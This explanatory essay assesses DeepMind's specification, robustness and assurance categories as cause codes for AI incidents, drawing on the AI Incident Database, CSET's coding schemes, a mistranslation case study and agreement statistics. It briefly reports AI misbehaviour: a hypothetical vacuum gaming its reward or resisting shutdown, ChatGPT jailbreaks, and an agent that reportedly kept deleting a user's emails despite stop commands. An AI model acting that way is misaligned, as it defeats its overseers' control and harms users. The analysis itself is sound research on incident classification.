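# Specification, robustness and assurance as cause codes for AI incidents: how useful they are to incident analysts

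## What a cause code is for, and where the three categories came from

A cause code is a label from a fixed list that records why an incident happened. Industries with a long history of accidents use these codes to compare events across years and sites. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a list of three categories for AI, called specification, robustness and assurance. They used it to sort the technical problems of AI safety, the field that studies why AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. In 2021, a group at Georgetown University began to use the three categories as cause codes for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which an AI service failed its users. Whether a list made by researchers suits incident analysts depends first on what the analysts use codes for.

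### What an analyst does with a code

NERC's *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020) sets out a routine for coding events on the North American power grid, whose reliability NERC oversees. Trained analysts first work out what happened in a reportable event, and only then assign codes that condense their findings. Trends in the collected codes help managers choose corrective actions, which are changes that keep an event from happening again.

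The closest thing to a shared file of AI events is the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies and civil society organisations, opened it to the public in November 2020. The database groups reports from the popular, trade and academic press under numbered incidents, and anyone may submit a report. In September 2026, the newest incident on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, though the number is an identifier and not an exact count.

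*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the database, gives the example of a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" returned 40 reports, including a case in which police arrested a user after a machine translated the status update "good morning" as "attack them". A cause code should also find incidents that share a mechanism but are described in different words. In another of McGregor's examples, an engineer working on a self-driving car has good reason to study a case in China in which a woman was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. A search for car crashes would not find this case, yet a car's cameras could make the same mistake.

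Analysts also use cause codes to count incidents. McGregor noted that researchers could hardly show whether incidents in policing were becoming more or less frequent, because nobody tracked them as a population. Comparing counts over time requires a stable list of codes, and people who maintain such lists take care to keep the counts comparable. When the US Department of Energy (2024) revised its standard for causal analysis, it left the retired codes in place, explained why it had retired each one, and suggested equivalents so that sites could still compare new events with old ones.

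The last use of a cause code is to choose a corrective action. In McGregor's translation case, the risk officer would learn that no technology of the time could rule out such an error, and that good practice was to tell readers clearly that a machine had translated the text. The remedy was therefore a change to the interface, and a code that named only the fault in the translation model would have led the risk officer to look for a fix in the model instead.

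### Who assigns the code, and from what evidence

An outside coder works from press reports and public documents. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an AI incident. Aviation has a long history of mandatory reports that include analytical findings. AI had no such mandate when they wrote, so they had experts infer the potential and likely technical causes from public information. Causes can remain disputed even when press coverage is heavy. In 2020 the AIID held 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which McGregor cited as a case where people disagree about how much technology and human factors each contributed.

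The outside coder may now be a language model. A team at MIT uses one to rate the harm in each AIID incident from the reports, and publishes the ratings. The developer Arcola AI built and runs the system. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, a result from an article still to appear. The team also warns that the reports vary in quality and depth. Harm is easier to rate than cause, since a news story nearly always describes the harm but may not mention the cause.

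An inside investigator has the logs, the code, the configuration and access to the staff, so they don't need to guess at a broad category. A label like "robustness" is less specific than what they already know. They want one narrow enough to identify what somebody must change.

A regulator relies on other people's reports about systems it does not run, so it needs a code to mean the same thing whichever company applied it. Otherwise, a pattern across companies may reflect only differences in how they apply the code. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, had regulators in mind when they urged the US government to consider a repository of AI accident reports, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database. They suggested common reporting standards, confidentiality for commercially sensitive details, and perhaps compulsory disclosure of some kinds of incident.

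These needs conflict. A student working from three newspaper articles needs categories that are too broad for the engineer, and won't have enough information to use the engineer's narrower ones.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind researchers had already used two of the three categories in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (November 2017). The paper divides safety problems for reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward) into specification problems and robustness problems, depending on whether the agent has an incentive to solve them. An agent that becomes more robust will probably collect more reward, so its training already pushes it towards a solution. In a specification problem, the reward leaves out something the designers care about, and an agent that pursues the reward more skilfully gets no closer to what they wanted.

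Ortega and Maini added assurance in a post that *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced on 27 September 2018. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) summarises the scheme using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. In a specification problem, the behaviour that optimisation produces does not match the goal that people intended. For example, a vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. In a robustness problem, a disturbance or novelty makes the system unsafe, as when the vacuum breaks a vase, an object absent from its training data. Assurance concerns people's ability to understand the system and keep control of it. An assurance problem arises if the owner cannot easily and safely switch the vacuum off when it misbehaves.

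Ortega and Maini split specification further into the ideal specification (what people want), the design specification (what they build into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system then does). *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the levels with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is whatever the robot does in operation.

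Their real example is a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants' résumés. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, in effect selecting for candidates who resembled them. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

Separating the ideal, the design and the behaviour helps an investigator find where a system went wrong. If the design departs from the ideal, as at Amazon, the designers must change the objective. If the behaviour departs from the design, the objective may be sound and the problem may lie in the training, the data or the surroundings. Telling these cases apart requires information about all three levels. An outside coder usually learns the behaviour from a news story and guesses what the company wanted, but lacks the design, which is in the company's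 files.

The concept of a specification gap is also very broad. Rob Alexander of the University of York remarked on a system-safety mailing list that the problem was not restricted to machine learning or even to software, and he saw machine learning as a new way to produce an old discrepancy (Alexander 2018, *AI and safety*). Rudner and Toner extend the concept to offices, where managers who want staff to understand a subject require a yearly training session, and employees sit through it and ignore it. Although this breadth makes for a good concept, it makes specification risky as a cause code, since nearly every unwelcome outcome is a gap between what somebody wanted and what happened.

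### A list made to organise research

Ortega and Maini offered three areas of technical AI safety as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". They said that later posts on the blog would broadly fit within it, and they expected their views to change.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown adopted the three categories in an overview for policymakers and defined their scope more explicitly. In it, Rudner and Toner describe AI safety as a search for technical solutions. They leave out how to integrate AI systems into existing networks and how to train operators to work with them, though they say both deserve substantial attention. That is reasonable for a research survey, but it excludes two of the places an incident investigator would look early. Rudner and Toner also note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, because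 its designers are malicious or indifferent or because it fails in some way unrelated to specification.

Other researchers have found the list too short for their purposes. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (steering a system towards the right goals) and reducing hazards in deployment. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) accepts CSET's three categories as important for teams of people and AI systems but calls them "not sufficient". A similar three-part pattern still appears in one part of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which groups research into specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does.

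The division's durability is evidence that it suits research, where each heading names a kind of work to be done, but it is only weak evidence that the division suits incident analysis. A laboratory can fund work on robustness for years without anyone having to decide whether a particular crash was a robustness failure.

### From research areas to incident codes

In July 2021, Arnold and Toner, both at CSET, turned the research areas of specification, robustness and assurance into types of failure. They credited Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team with the framework. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Arnold and Toner wrote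 that failures "often" fit one of these types, not that they always do.

One of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios shows what the relabelling gains and loses. A power company's software reads a public data feed and decides which plants to run. During routine debugging, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of energy into the feed. The software shuts down several plants within seconds, and the region loses power. Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure. That label directs analysts to how the software handles bad data, and in the sequel the company has added a filter that discards obviously erroneous data. But the label does not direct them to the problem at the grid operator, where a test could write to a live feed.

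Arnold and Toner discuss such conditions as risk factors. They list competitive pressure, system complexity, operation too fast for humans to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. A coder with only the three failure types cannot record any of these.

In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) announced on 8 July 2021 that the AIID had its first complete classification. CSET had defined it, and a changing group of Georgetown students had applied it to every incident in the database. McGregor presented it as one of several possible accounts, since the AIID accepts multiple taxonomies on the view that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. He also warned that submitters came largely from the English-speaking world and that many worked at the Partnership's member organisations, which helps to explain why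 Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked among the most reported companies. A tally of causes in the AIID therefore covers only the incidents that such people noticed.

The scheme, now known as CSET v0, has more than two dozen fields, including the severity of harm, the sector and the system's autonomy. Specification, robustness and assurance share one field, "Causative factors within AI system", which covers only causes inside the system. No field records causes outside the system. The closest one records whether the harm was deliberate or accidental.

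The definitions had also changed by the time they reached the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. There, specification covers any case in which the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc", so any unintended behaviour could qualify. Arnold and Toner's definition was narrower, requiring the system to be pursuing the wrong thing. CSET's overview had tied assurance to whether operators can analyse and understand a system, while the coding field concerns whether anyone could monitor or control it during operation. An opaque model with a working off switch might therefore be an assurance problem under the older wording but not under the newer one.

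CSET later turned to classifying harms. By September 2026, the applied schemes on the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* were CSET's classification of harms, MIT's classification of risks, and a scheme for goals, methods and failures. CSET v0 was not among them.

### Three tests for a cause code

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for a classification with categories specific enough to apply to the database's data, definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and neither so many categories that it is unwieldy nor too few to be useful. These requirements and the ways analysts use codes suggest three tests for specification, robustness and assurance as cause codes.

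The codes must be reliable, meaning that two people with the same evidence assign the same code. They must also have coverage, which is the share of incidents in a collection to which a scheme can give at least one informative code. Coverage depends on which incidents people report. Of the five incidents at the top of the AI Incident Database's home page on 21 September 2026, only one was plainly a malfunction: a medical transcription tool added false drug use to a patient's record. The other four concerned people who allegedly or admittedly used a tool to stalk, humiliate or attack someone. Five entries are too few to generalize from, but deliberate misuse fits poorly in a field about factors within the AI system.

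The remaining test is whether the code points to a fix. If the only code were "computer problem", analysts would always agree on it and it would cover nearly every incident, but engineers couldn't use it to decide what to fix.

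## How an analyst assigns specification, robustness or assurance to an incident

The Georgetown students who applied CSET v0 worked from the reports that the AIID holds on each incident. They annotated about 100 incidents over a year, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), CSET's account of its later scheme.

### The CSET v0 procedure

A coder reads the reports on an incident, summarises it, and fills in fields such as harm, sector and developer. For the cause field, the coder follows the AI Incident Database's instructions and indicates which of the three types of failure, "if any", describe the incident. Here, specification means unintended behaviour, robustness means unsafe operation caused by the system's surroundings or inputs, and assurance means a lack of adequate monitoring or control.

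Coders could choose more than one type, and the database has 118 labels on 100 incidents. A fourth label, "unknown/unclear", suits a coder who cannot tell what went wrong. A coder who knows the cause but finds that no type fits should presumably leave the field empty, since the instruction includes the words "if any". The published counts have no entry for that outcome, so a reader cannot tell a field left blank on purpose from one that nobody filled in.

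There is no field for the coder's reasons for choosing a label, so a later analyst who doubts the label has to reread the reports and guess at the reasoning.

According to the database, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, others review their annotations, and a random selection then goes through quality control before publication. But this description may apply only to CSET v1, the scheme that replaced v0, because it calls the scheme "the second edition" and also appears on a page for v1. McGregor's 2021 announcement of the first scheme does not mention a second annotator.

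### Incident 72: a greeting that became a threat

The mistranslated greeting in McGregor's example of the risk officer is incident 72 in the AIID. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with a colloquial Arabic greeting as the caption. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so police took the picture and the translation as a plan for an attack. They arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and recognised their mistake while questioning him.

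The AI Incident Database's *Incident 72* page collects 26 reports, but many of them retell one story from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, one is a Hacker News discussion thread, and another is about a Kansas trooper who used Google Translate at a traffic stop. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release, and would neither confirm nor deny the other details in Haaretz's story.

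The coder has very little information from Facebook about the technical cause. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* carried a statement from Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language technologies group. He apologised and said that the translation systems had made an error and that Facebook had taken steps to address it, but he did not identify the fault or the steps.

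**Specification.** To show that Facebook had given the software a wrong objective, a coder would need to know what the company trained it to do and how it judged the results. The objective would be wrong if, for example, the training score penalized turning a greeting into a threat no more than a clumsy phrase, because users care far more about the first error. Neither Ayan's statement nor the accounts by Gizmodo and Magid describe the training objective or how Facebook judged the results.

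To assign robustness in this case, the coder would need evidence that the caption differed from the text the software was trained on. Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017) recalled that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August, and quoted Ayan's remark at the time that the company saw "a lot of informal language and slang acronyms". Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* adds that the many dialects of Arabic make it particularly difficult for translation software. These reports make a robustness failure plausible in general, but they don't establish that one occurred here.

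Readers of a linguistics blog tried to go further in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). They proposed several mechanisms:

- The software had too little paired Arabic and Hebrew text, so it translated through English and lost the meaning on the way.
- It swapped one letter, which turns the greeting into a verb meaning "slaughter". A commenter who raised this idea also saw its weakness, since the output was the milder "hurt".
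- It confused the greeting with a similar-looking word that does mean "hurt".
- It had rarely met the greeting, which is more common in speech than in formal writing.
- It chose an obscure dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning".

The commenters had no access to the system and disagreed with each other, but in most of their explanations the software handled language badly because it was rare, colloquial or easy to confuse with something else. None of the explanations involves a wrong objective. An inside investigator could have quickly narrowed the list by checking how often the greeting occurred in the training text and whether the software coped with the formal phrase for "good morning". They could also have checked the logs to see whether the translation went through English.

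The **assurance** code requires evidence that people could not adequately monitor or control the software during operation. Facebook was making about 4.5 billion translations a day, according to a passage quoted in the incident's entry, so nobody could have checked each one beforehand. However, one Language Log commenter noticed a link inviting readers to rate the translation, and the company did intervene afterwards. The police could also have asked an Arabic speaker. Their failure to do so is the clearest error in the file, but it doesn't support this code, because the CSET definition depends on whether anyone could monitor the system, not whether they did.

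CSET v0 recorded specification alone.

Other codings of the same incident lean toward robustness. In the entry under Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF), the coder notes that the dialect was presumably not well represented in the training data, which is a robustness explanation. MIT's machine-assigned risk category is "Lack of capability or robustness". This is weaker evidence against the CSET label, because the category also covers software that simply performs poorly.

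The other v0 fields for incident 72 show that the coder decided what counted as the system before assigning a cause. The coder rated the system's autonomy as high, meaning that no human takes part in carrying out its action, and answered "No" on use by the public sector. Both answers are reasonable if the system is Facebook's translator. Both would change if the system were the police practice of reading posts through that translator, because the software supplied information and public officials decided what to do with it. The choice of system boundary largely determined which causes the code could capture.

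### The narrow and the broad reading of specification

CSET's definitions support taking specification to mean either a wrong objective or any unwanted behaviour. The label on incident 72 is hard to defend under the first meaning but easy under the second.

On the narrow reading, which follows Arnold and Toner, a specification failure occurs only when the system pursues the wrong thing because its design departs from the ideal. Hoffmann and Frase appear to share this reading, since they list "poor performance, bias or misspecification" as separate internal failures of AI.

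On the broad reading, any gap between what people wanted and what the system did is a specification failure, whatever the cause. The v0 field is worded this way, so a coder who applies it consistently will label every bug a specification failure.

The two readings differ on configuration errors, meaning wrong, missing or conflicting settings in a system that may otherwise be sound. For example, a translation service might estimate its confidence in each translation and hide any that score below 0.90. An engineer updating the settings types 0.09 instead. The service then shows thousands of translations it should have hidden, and one of them leads to someone's arrest.

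An analyst who reads the three categories narrowly cannot assign any of them to this incident. Specification does not apply because the model's objective is unchanged. Robustness does not apply because the posts are of the usual kind and the model handles them as it did the day before. Assurance does not apply because the staff can see the setting and correct it at any time. "Unknown/unclear" would also be wrong, because everyone knows the cause. An analyst who reads the categories broadly assigns specification, because the designers intended to hide doubtful translations and the service showed them.

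| Cause of the failure | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon trained its résumé tool to favour people like its past hires | Specification | Specification |
| A translator meets a dialect that is rare in its training data | Robustness | Robustness and specification |
| An engineer types 0.09 instead of 0.90 | No code | Specification |

Coding a wrong threshold as a specification failure turns the narrow reading into the broad one. The threshold is arguably part of the design, since Ortega and Maini's design level is not limited to a training objective, and a wrong threshold would then be a gap between ideal and design. But the same argument applies to every setting and every line of code in the product. An analyst who retrieves all the specification failures will then find mistyped numbers beside badly chosen goals, and the remedies for these have little in common. A company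 prevents typing errors by checking changes before they go live, while correcting a badly chosen goal means rethinking what the system is for.

The v0 counts suggest that the students did not consistently use the broad reading. In a separate field, they classed 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, which the scheme defines as cases where harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. Unexpected behaviour is nearly the same as behaviour that departs from intentions, so students who consistently used the broad reading would have given almost all 72 the specification code. Only 45 incidents have it, so at least 27 accidents lack a label that the literal definition seems to require. Some students may have read specification narrowly, or stopped once they had found a better fit under robustness. Either way, the 45 probably mix wrong objectives with ordinary malfunctions, and an analyst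 cannot separate them using the counts alone.

The definition also leaves open whose intentions matter, since it mentions the "designer, operator, etc". Hoffmann and Frase treat the use of AI tools to make fake pornography of others as misuse by the user, not a failure of the AI. The tool does what its operator wants, but if its designer never wanted such images, an analyst who reads the definition broadly could still call the case a specification failure.

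### How to measure agreement between coders

If two people read specification differently, they will assign different codes to the same evidence. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of incidents on which the coders gave the same answer. Chance agreement is the share on which they would be expected to match if each assigned answers at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

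Suppose two coders each decide whether 100 incidents are specification failures, and each says yes to 45. They both say yes to 30 incidents and both say no to 40, so observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, they would both say yes 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the time and both say no 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the time, for a total of 0.505. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 50 incidents, more than two thirds of the 70 on which the coders agreed.

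The next table compares this case with two others, also invented. In the second case, both coders read specification so broadly that they apply it to nearly every incident. In the third, one coder reads it narrowly and the other broadly, and the broad coder tags every incident that the narrow coder tags.

| Readings | Yes, first coder | Yes, second coder | Same answer | Chance agreement | Kappa |
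|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but imprecise | 45 | 45 | 70 | 0.505 | 0.39 |
| Both broad | 95 | 95 | 92 | 0.905 | 0.16 |
| One narrow, one broad | 20 | 70 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The two broad coders give the same answer 92 times, yet their kappa is the lowest of the three. When a code fits almost every incident, two people can agree on it without looking at the evidence, and kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. The coders in the last row each apply a different definition correctly. More training in reading press reports would not help them, because they need a decision about what the word means.

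Cohen's kappa assumes that two coders each choose exactly one answer per incident. The v0 field allowed several, so an analyst would need to calculate a separate kappa for each code, treating it as a yes-or-no question, as in these examples. They would also need the coders' answers from before any review, because the published labels would omit any disagreements that reviewers had settled.

The AI Incident Database publishes counts for the v0 cause field but no kappa or other measure of annotator agreement, and Hoffmann and Frase do not supply one for the cause codes either. They do report that their annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and Hoffmann and Frase accept that reasonable people could differ over whether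 that harmed anyone. Agreement on causes is probably lower, since press reports describe causes less often than harms, though this is a guess.

### What happened to the field in CSET v1

CSET dropped the cause field from its next scheme, v1. None of the several dozen v1 fields listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page covers specification, robustness or assurance. The annotator decides whether the incident involved an AI system, whether the system's behaviour has a direct and clear link to the outcome, and who or what was harmed. A few fields relate to causes. One records abnormal operating conditions, though annotators mostly leave it blank. Others record whether the system was interacting with another AI, and whether its makers or users meant it to do harm.

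Hoffmann and Frase explain that, under the new test, the AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. They deliberately do not define how the AI must be involved. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi fails the test, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. An analyst who read v0 broadly could have called that crash a specification failure, since nobody intended the train to roll into a wall.

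Hoffmann and Frase give no reason for removing the field, but their account contains two that would justify it. The first is that developers rarely publish how they build their systems, so reports often lack technical detail, and v1 warns annotators that they probably won't have enough information even to name the AI methods involved. An annotator who can't find out what kind of model failed will struggle to say why it failed. The second is that harm can occur without any system failure, when people use AI to hurt others, make mistakes in operating it, or use it exactly as intended with bad effects. Specification, robustness and assurance are all types of failure, so they don't naturally fit these cases.

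CSET may also have had less need for the field by then. Pittaras and McGregor had already presented GMF, a scheme for classifying technical causes, and had described CSET's causative factors as a limited set of high-level categories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats the two schemes as complementary because CSET's covers harm and GMF covers the causes of failure. By then, 214 incidents had classifications under CSET's harm scheme.

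## What share of incidents the three categories can code

Coverage is the share of incidents in the collection that have at least one of the three categories. A label of "unknown/unclear" does not count as a category.

Which incidents belong in the total depends on the analyst's question. A regulator who wants to know how much recorded harm the categories can account for should count every incident, including scams and deepfakes. An engineering manager who wants fewer malfunctions can reasonably leave out incidents that somebody caused on purpose. A researcher testing the scheme may also leave out incidents whose cause nobody has established, since no list of causes could code them. Both exclusions mostly remove incidents that the categories handle badly, so both tend to raise the share the categories can code.

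### The CSET v0 counts

The AI Incident Database shows 45 specification labels, 35 robustness labels, 16 assurance labels and 22 marked "unknown/unclear" for the 100 incidents under CSET v0. These add up to more than 100 because some incidents carry more than one label.

Coders who chose "unknown/unclear" presumably chose nothing else, so at most 78 incidents (78%) can have one of the three categories. Coverage could be as low as 45%, but only if every robustness and assurance label were on an incident that also had a specification label and coders had left the field blank for 33 incidents. Coverage is probably near the top of this range, because students whose job was to fill in the field are unlikely to have skipped a third of the collection.

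The assumption about "unknown/unclear" could be wrong, because a coder might tick it alongside "robustness" to signal a guess. If that happened often enough, coverage could reach 96%. McGregor's announcement of the scheme links to a weekly copy of the whole database. An analyst could replace the range with an exact figure by counting the incidents in that copy that have at least one of the three labels.

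The choice of denominator matters as much as the overlap. Suppose coders left nothing blank, so that 78 of the 100 incidents have a category. If an analyst drops the 22 unknowns, coverage becomes 78 out of 78, or 100%, but only because the calculation excludes every incident without a category. Some of the unknowns may be incidents whose cause the coders understood but could not match to a category. If the analyst instead keeps only the 72 incidents that coders classed as accidents, coverage is between 69% and 100%, depending on how many of the unknowns were accidents.

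The 100 incidents are also old, since they are the whole database as it stood in mid-2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most common tags for what the systems did were decision support, autonomous driving, recommendation, and facial and image recognition. Only four incidents were classed as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, so the v0 labels apply to about 7% of them. They also found that contributors fill in the optional classification fields inconsistently. GMF, the scheme for technical causes, covered 188 of more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* appeared. An analyst who searches the database by cause code will therefore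 miss most incidents, however many the codes could cover in principle.

### Six mechanisms of harm

A more recent CSET study gives a much lower figure. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) examined the chain of events between deployment and harm in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already classified, rather than starting from a list of technical failures. She found six recurring patterns, which she calls mechanisms. Because CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, she then checked these mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

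The examples in this table are Hoffmann's. The last column compares each mechanism with the three categories as CSET v0 defines them.

| Mechanism | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries, because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy | Usually specification or robustness |
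| Failure of human oversight | A voice-recognition tool flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspected cheating, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid | Assurance, on a generous reading |
| Attack on an AI system | Soon after ChatGPT's release, users wrote prompts that got round its safeguards and produced violent content | Robustness |
| Integration harm | Starbucks's scheduling software worked as planned and left staff with unpredictable hours | None |
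| Misuse | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with software from ElevenLabs | None |
| Harm by design | Developers release apps that make fake nude images of real people | None |

Hoffmann defines AI failure as an error, a malfunction, a loss of performance or biased output. She found it in 89 of the 200 incidents, or 44.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 51%, which accounts only for random sampling error. Hoffmann does not describe a second coder for the sample, so her study does not show how many incidents another reader would have classified differently.

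Even 44.5% is too high if the analyst reads specification narrowly. Hoffmann's definition of AI failure includes ordinary bugs, and some of these, like the mistyped threshold in the translation example, fit none of the three categories. The Arkansas case would be one of them if the state had chosen a sound rule for allocating care and a programmer made a mistake when coding it.

The three categories do not cover misuse or harm by design, because in both the system does what its user wants. A coder could stretch specification to include the ElevenLabs case by arguing that the designer did not intend the harm. That argument fails for an app whose developer and user both want the harm.

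Integration harm is harder to assign to one of the three categories. Starbucks got the software it wanted, which matched staff hours to expected customers, and neither Starbucks nor its supplier saw it depart from that purpose. A critic could still call this a specification failure, because the objective left out the workers' need for steady hours.

A clearer case is the Chicago police department's use of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Its alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency line, and made fewer arrests when they got there. Because the alerts took up officers' time, the harm would have occurred even if every alert had been accurate, and a coder looking for a fault inside the system would find nothing to code.

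### Counting oversight failures as assurance

The reviewers of the English tests could have overruled the tool but didn't, much like the police in the mistranslation case. A strict coder would therefore not assign the assurance code. A more lenient coder would assign it, arguing that oversight that fails so consistently was never adequate.

The lenient choice adds less coverage than it seems to. An incident with an oversight failure raises the total only if the AI did not also fail, because otherwise the incident is already among the 89. A reviewer can approve an AI's mistake only if the AI makes one, and Hoffmann notes that the two mechanisms often occur together. If 40 of the 200 incidents involved an oversight failure (an invented number) and 30 of those also involved an AI failure, coverage would rise from 44.5% to 49.5%. If only 10 of the 40 did, it would rise to 59.5%.

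For 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one to do harm. The three categories cover neither case, so coverage is the same either way. If none of the 48 also involved an AI or oversight failure, the categories can code at most 152 of the 200 incidents, or 76%.

Hoffmann also reports that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, so at least 101 were unintended, and at most 152 under the same assumption about the 48. If all 89 AI failures were unintended, they make up between 59% and 88% of the unintended incidents.

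The assurance label can also mislead when it increases the share of incidents that can be coded. NarxCare gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Many American states require doctors to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores, and patients in chronic pain struggle to get medication. An assurance code would record that human control failed, but the doctors did not exercise control because of the threat of prosecution, which has nothing to do with the software's controls.

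### The incidents that people record now

CSET's coders found few deliberate harms in 2021, but the collection has changed since. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has machine-assigned labels for 988 incidents, with 560 labelled unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 neither. The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose tracker draws on the same database, now classes about half of incidents as intentional and lists generating deepfake video as the most common purpose of the systems involved.

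The MIT AI Risk Repository found that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. In an older edition of its *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 346 incidents that the AIID logged in 2025, the news site Cybernews filed 179 under deepfakes (TechRound, 2026).

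This shift may be enough to explain why coverage is so much lower in Hoffmann's sample than in v0. Suppose the categories fit 78% of unintentional incidents and no intentional ones. In a collection where 57% of incidents are unintentional, as on the AIID's MIT page, coverage would be 0.78 × 0.57, or about 44%. The close match with Hoffmann's 44.5% is partly luck, since v0 included some incidents that were not accidents. Still, coverage can fall by nearly half even if the categories fit unintentional incidents as well as before.

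A falling share also does not mean fewer malfunctions. If malicious actors caused 57% of all 346 incidents in 2025, about 150 incidents had another cause, more than CSET's students coded in total.

The MIT labels also allow a rough check on coverage. The subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness" contains 253 of the 988 incidents, or 26%. This underestimates coverage because each incident gets only one subdomain. A biased hiring tool would go under discrimination and a chatbot's invented fact under misinformation, although either could be a specification or robustness failure. Adding the 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and the 105 of false or misleading information brings the total to 473, or 48%.

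The next table compares these estimates with the earlier ones. The figures for v0 assume that coders left no field blank and never combined "unknown/unclear" with another code, and those for the MIT labels assume that every incident in the numerator was unintentional.

| Collection | Coverage of all incidents | Coverage of unintended incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSET v0, incidents added by mid-2021 | 78% | 69–100% |
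| Hoffmann's random sample, AI failures only | 44.5% | 59–88% |
| 988 AIID incidents with MIT labels | 26–48% | 45–84% |

The newest incidents look much the same. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 into ten themes. In four of them, people mostly used working tools to deceive or abuse others:

- scams and impersonation (27)
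- political influence (25)
- synthetic sexual imagery (12)
- other misuse of synthetic media, with some breaches of privacy (12)

These make up 76 incidents, just over half. Two other themes consist mostly of malfunctions and together make up 37 incidents, or 25%. One covers invented citations and other errors in formal records (19 incidents), and the other covers robotaxis, delivery robots and other machines in the physical world (18 incidents).

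The categories fit some of the remaining 35 incidents but not others. For example, the theme for AI agents and cybersecurity includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop, which is a very clear assurance failure. The same theme includes a ransomware operator who reportedly used a language model to attack a company's database, which is misuse. Coverage would be 49% if the categories fitted all 35 incidents and 25% if they fitted none.

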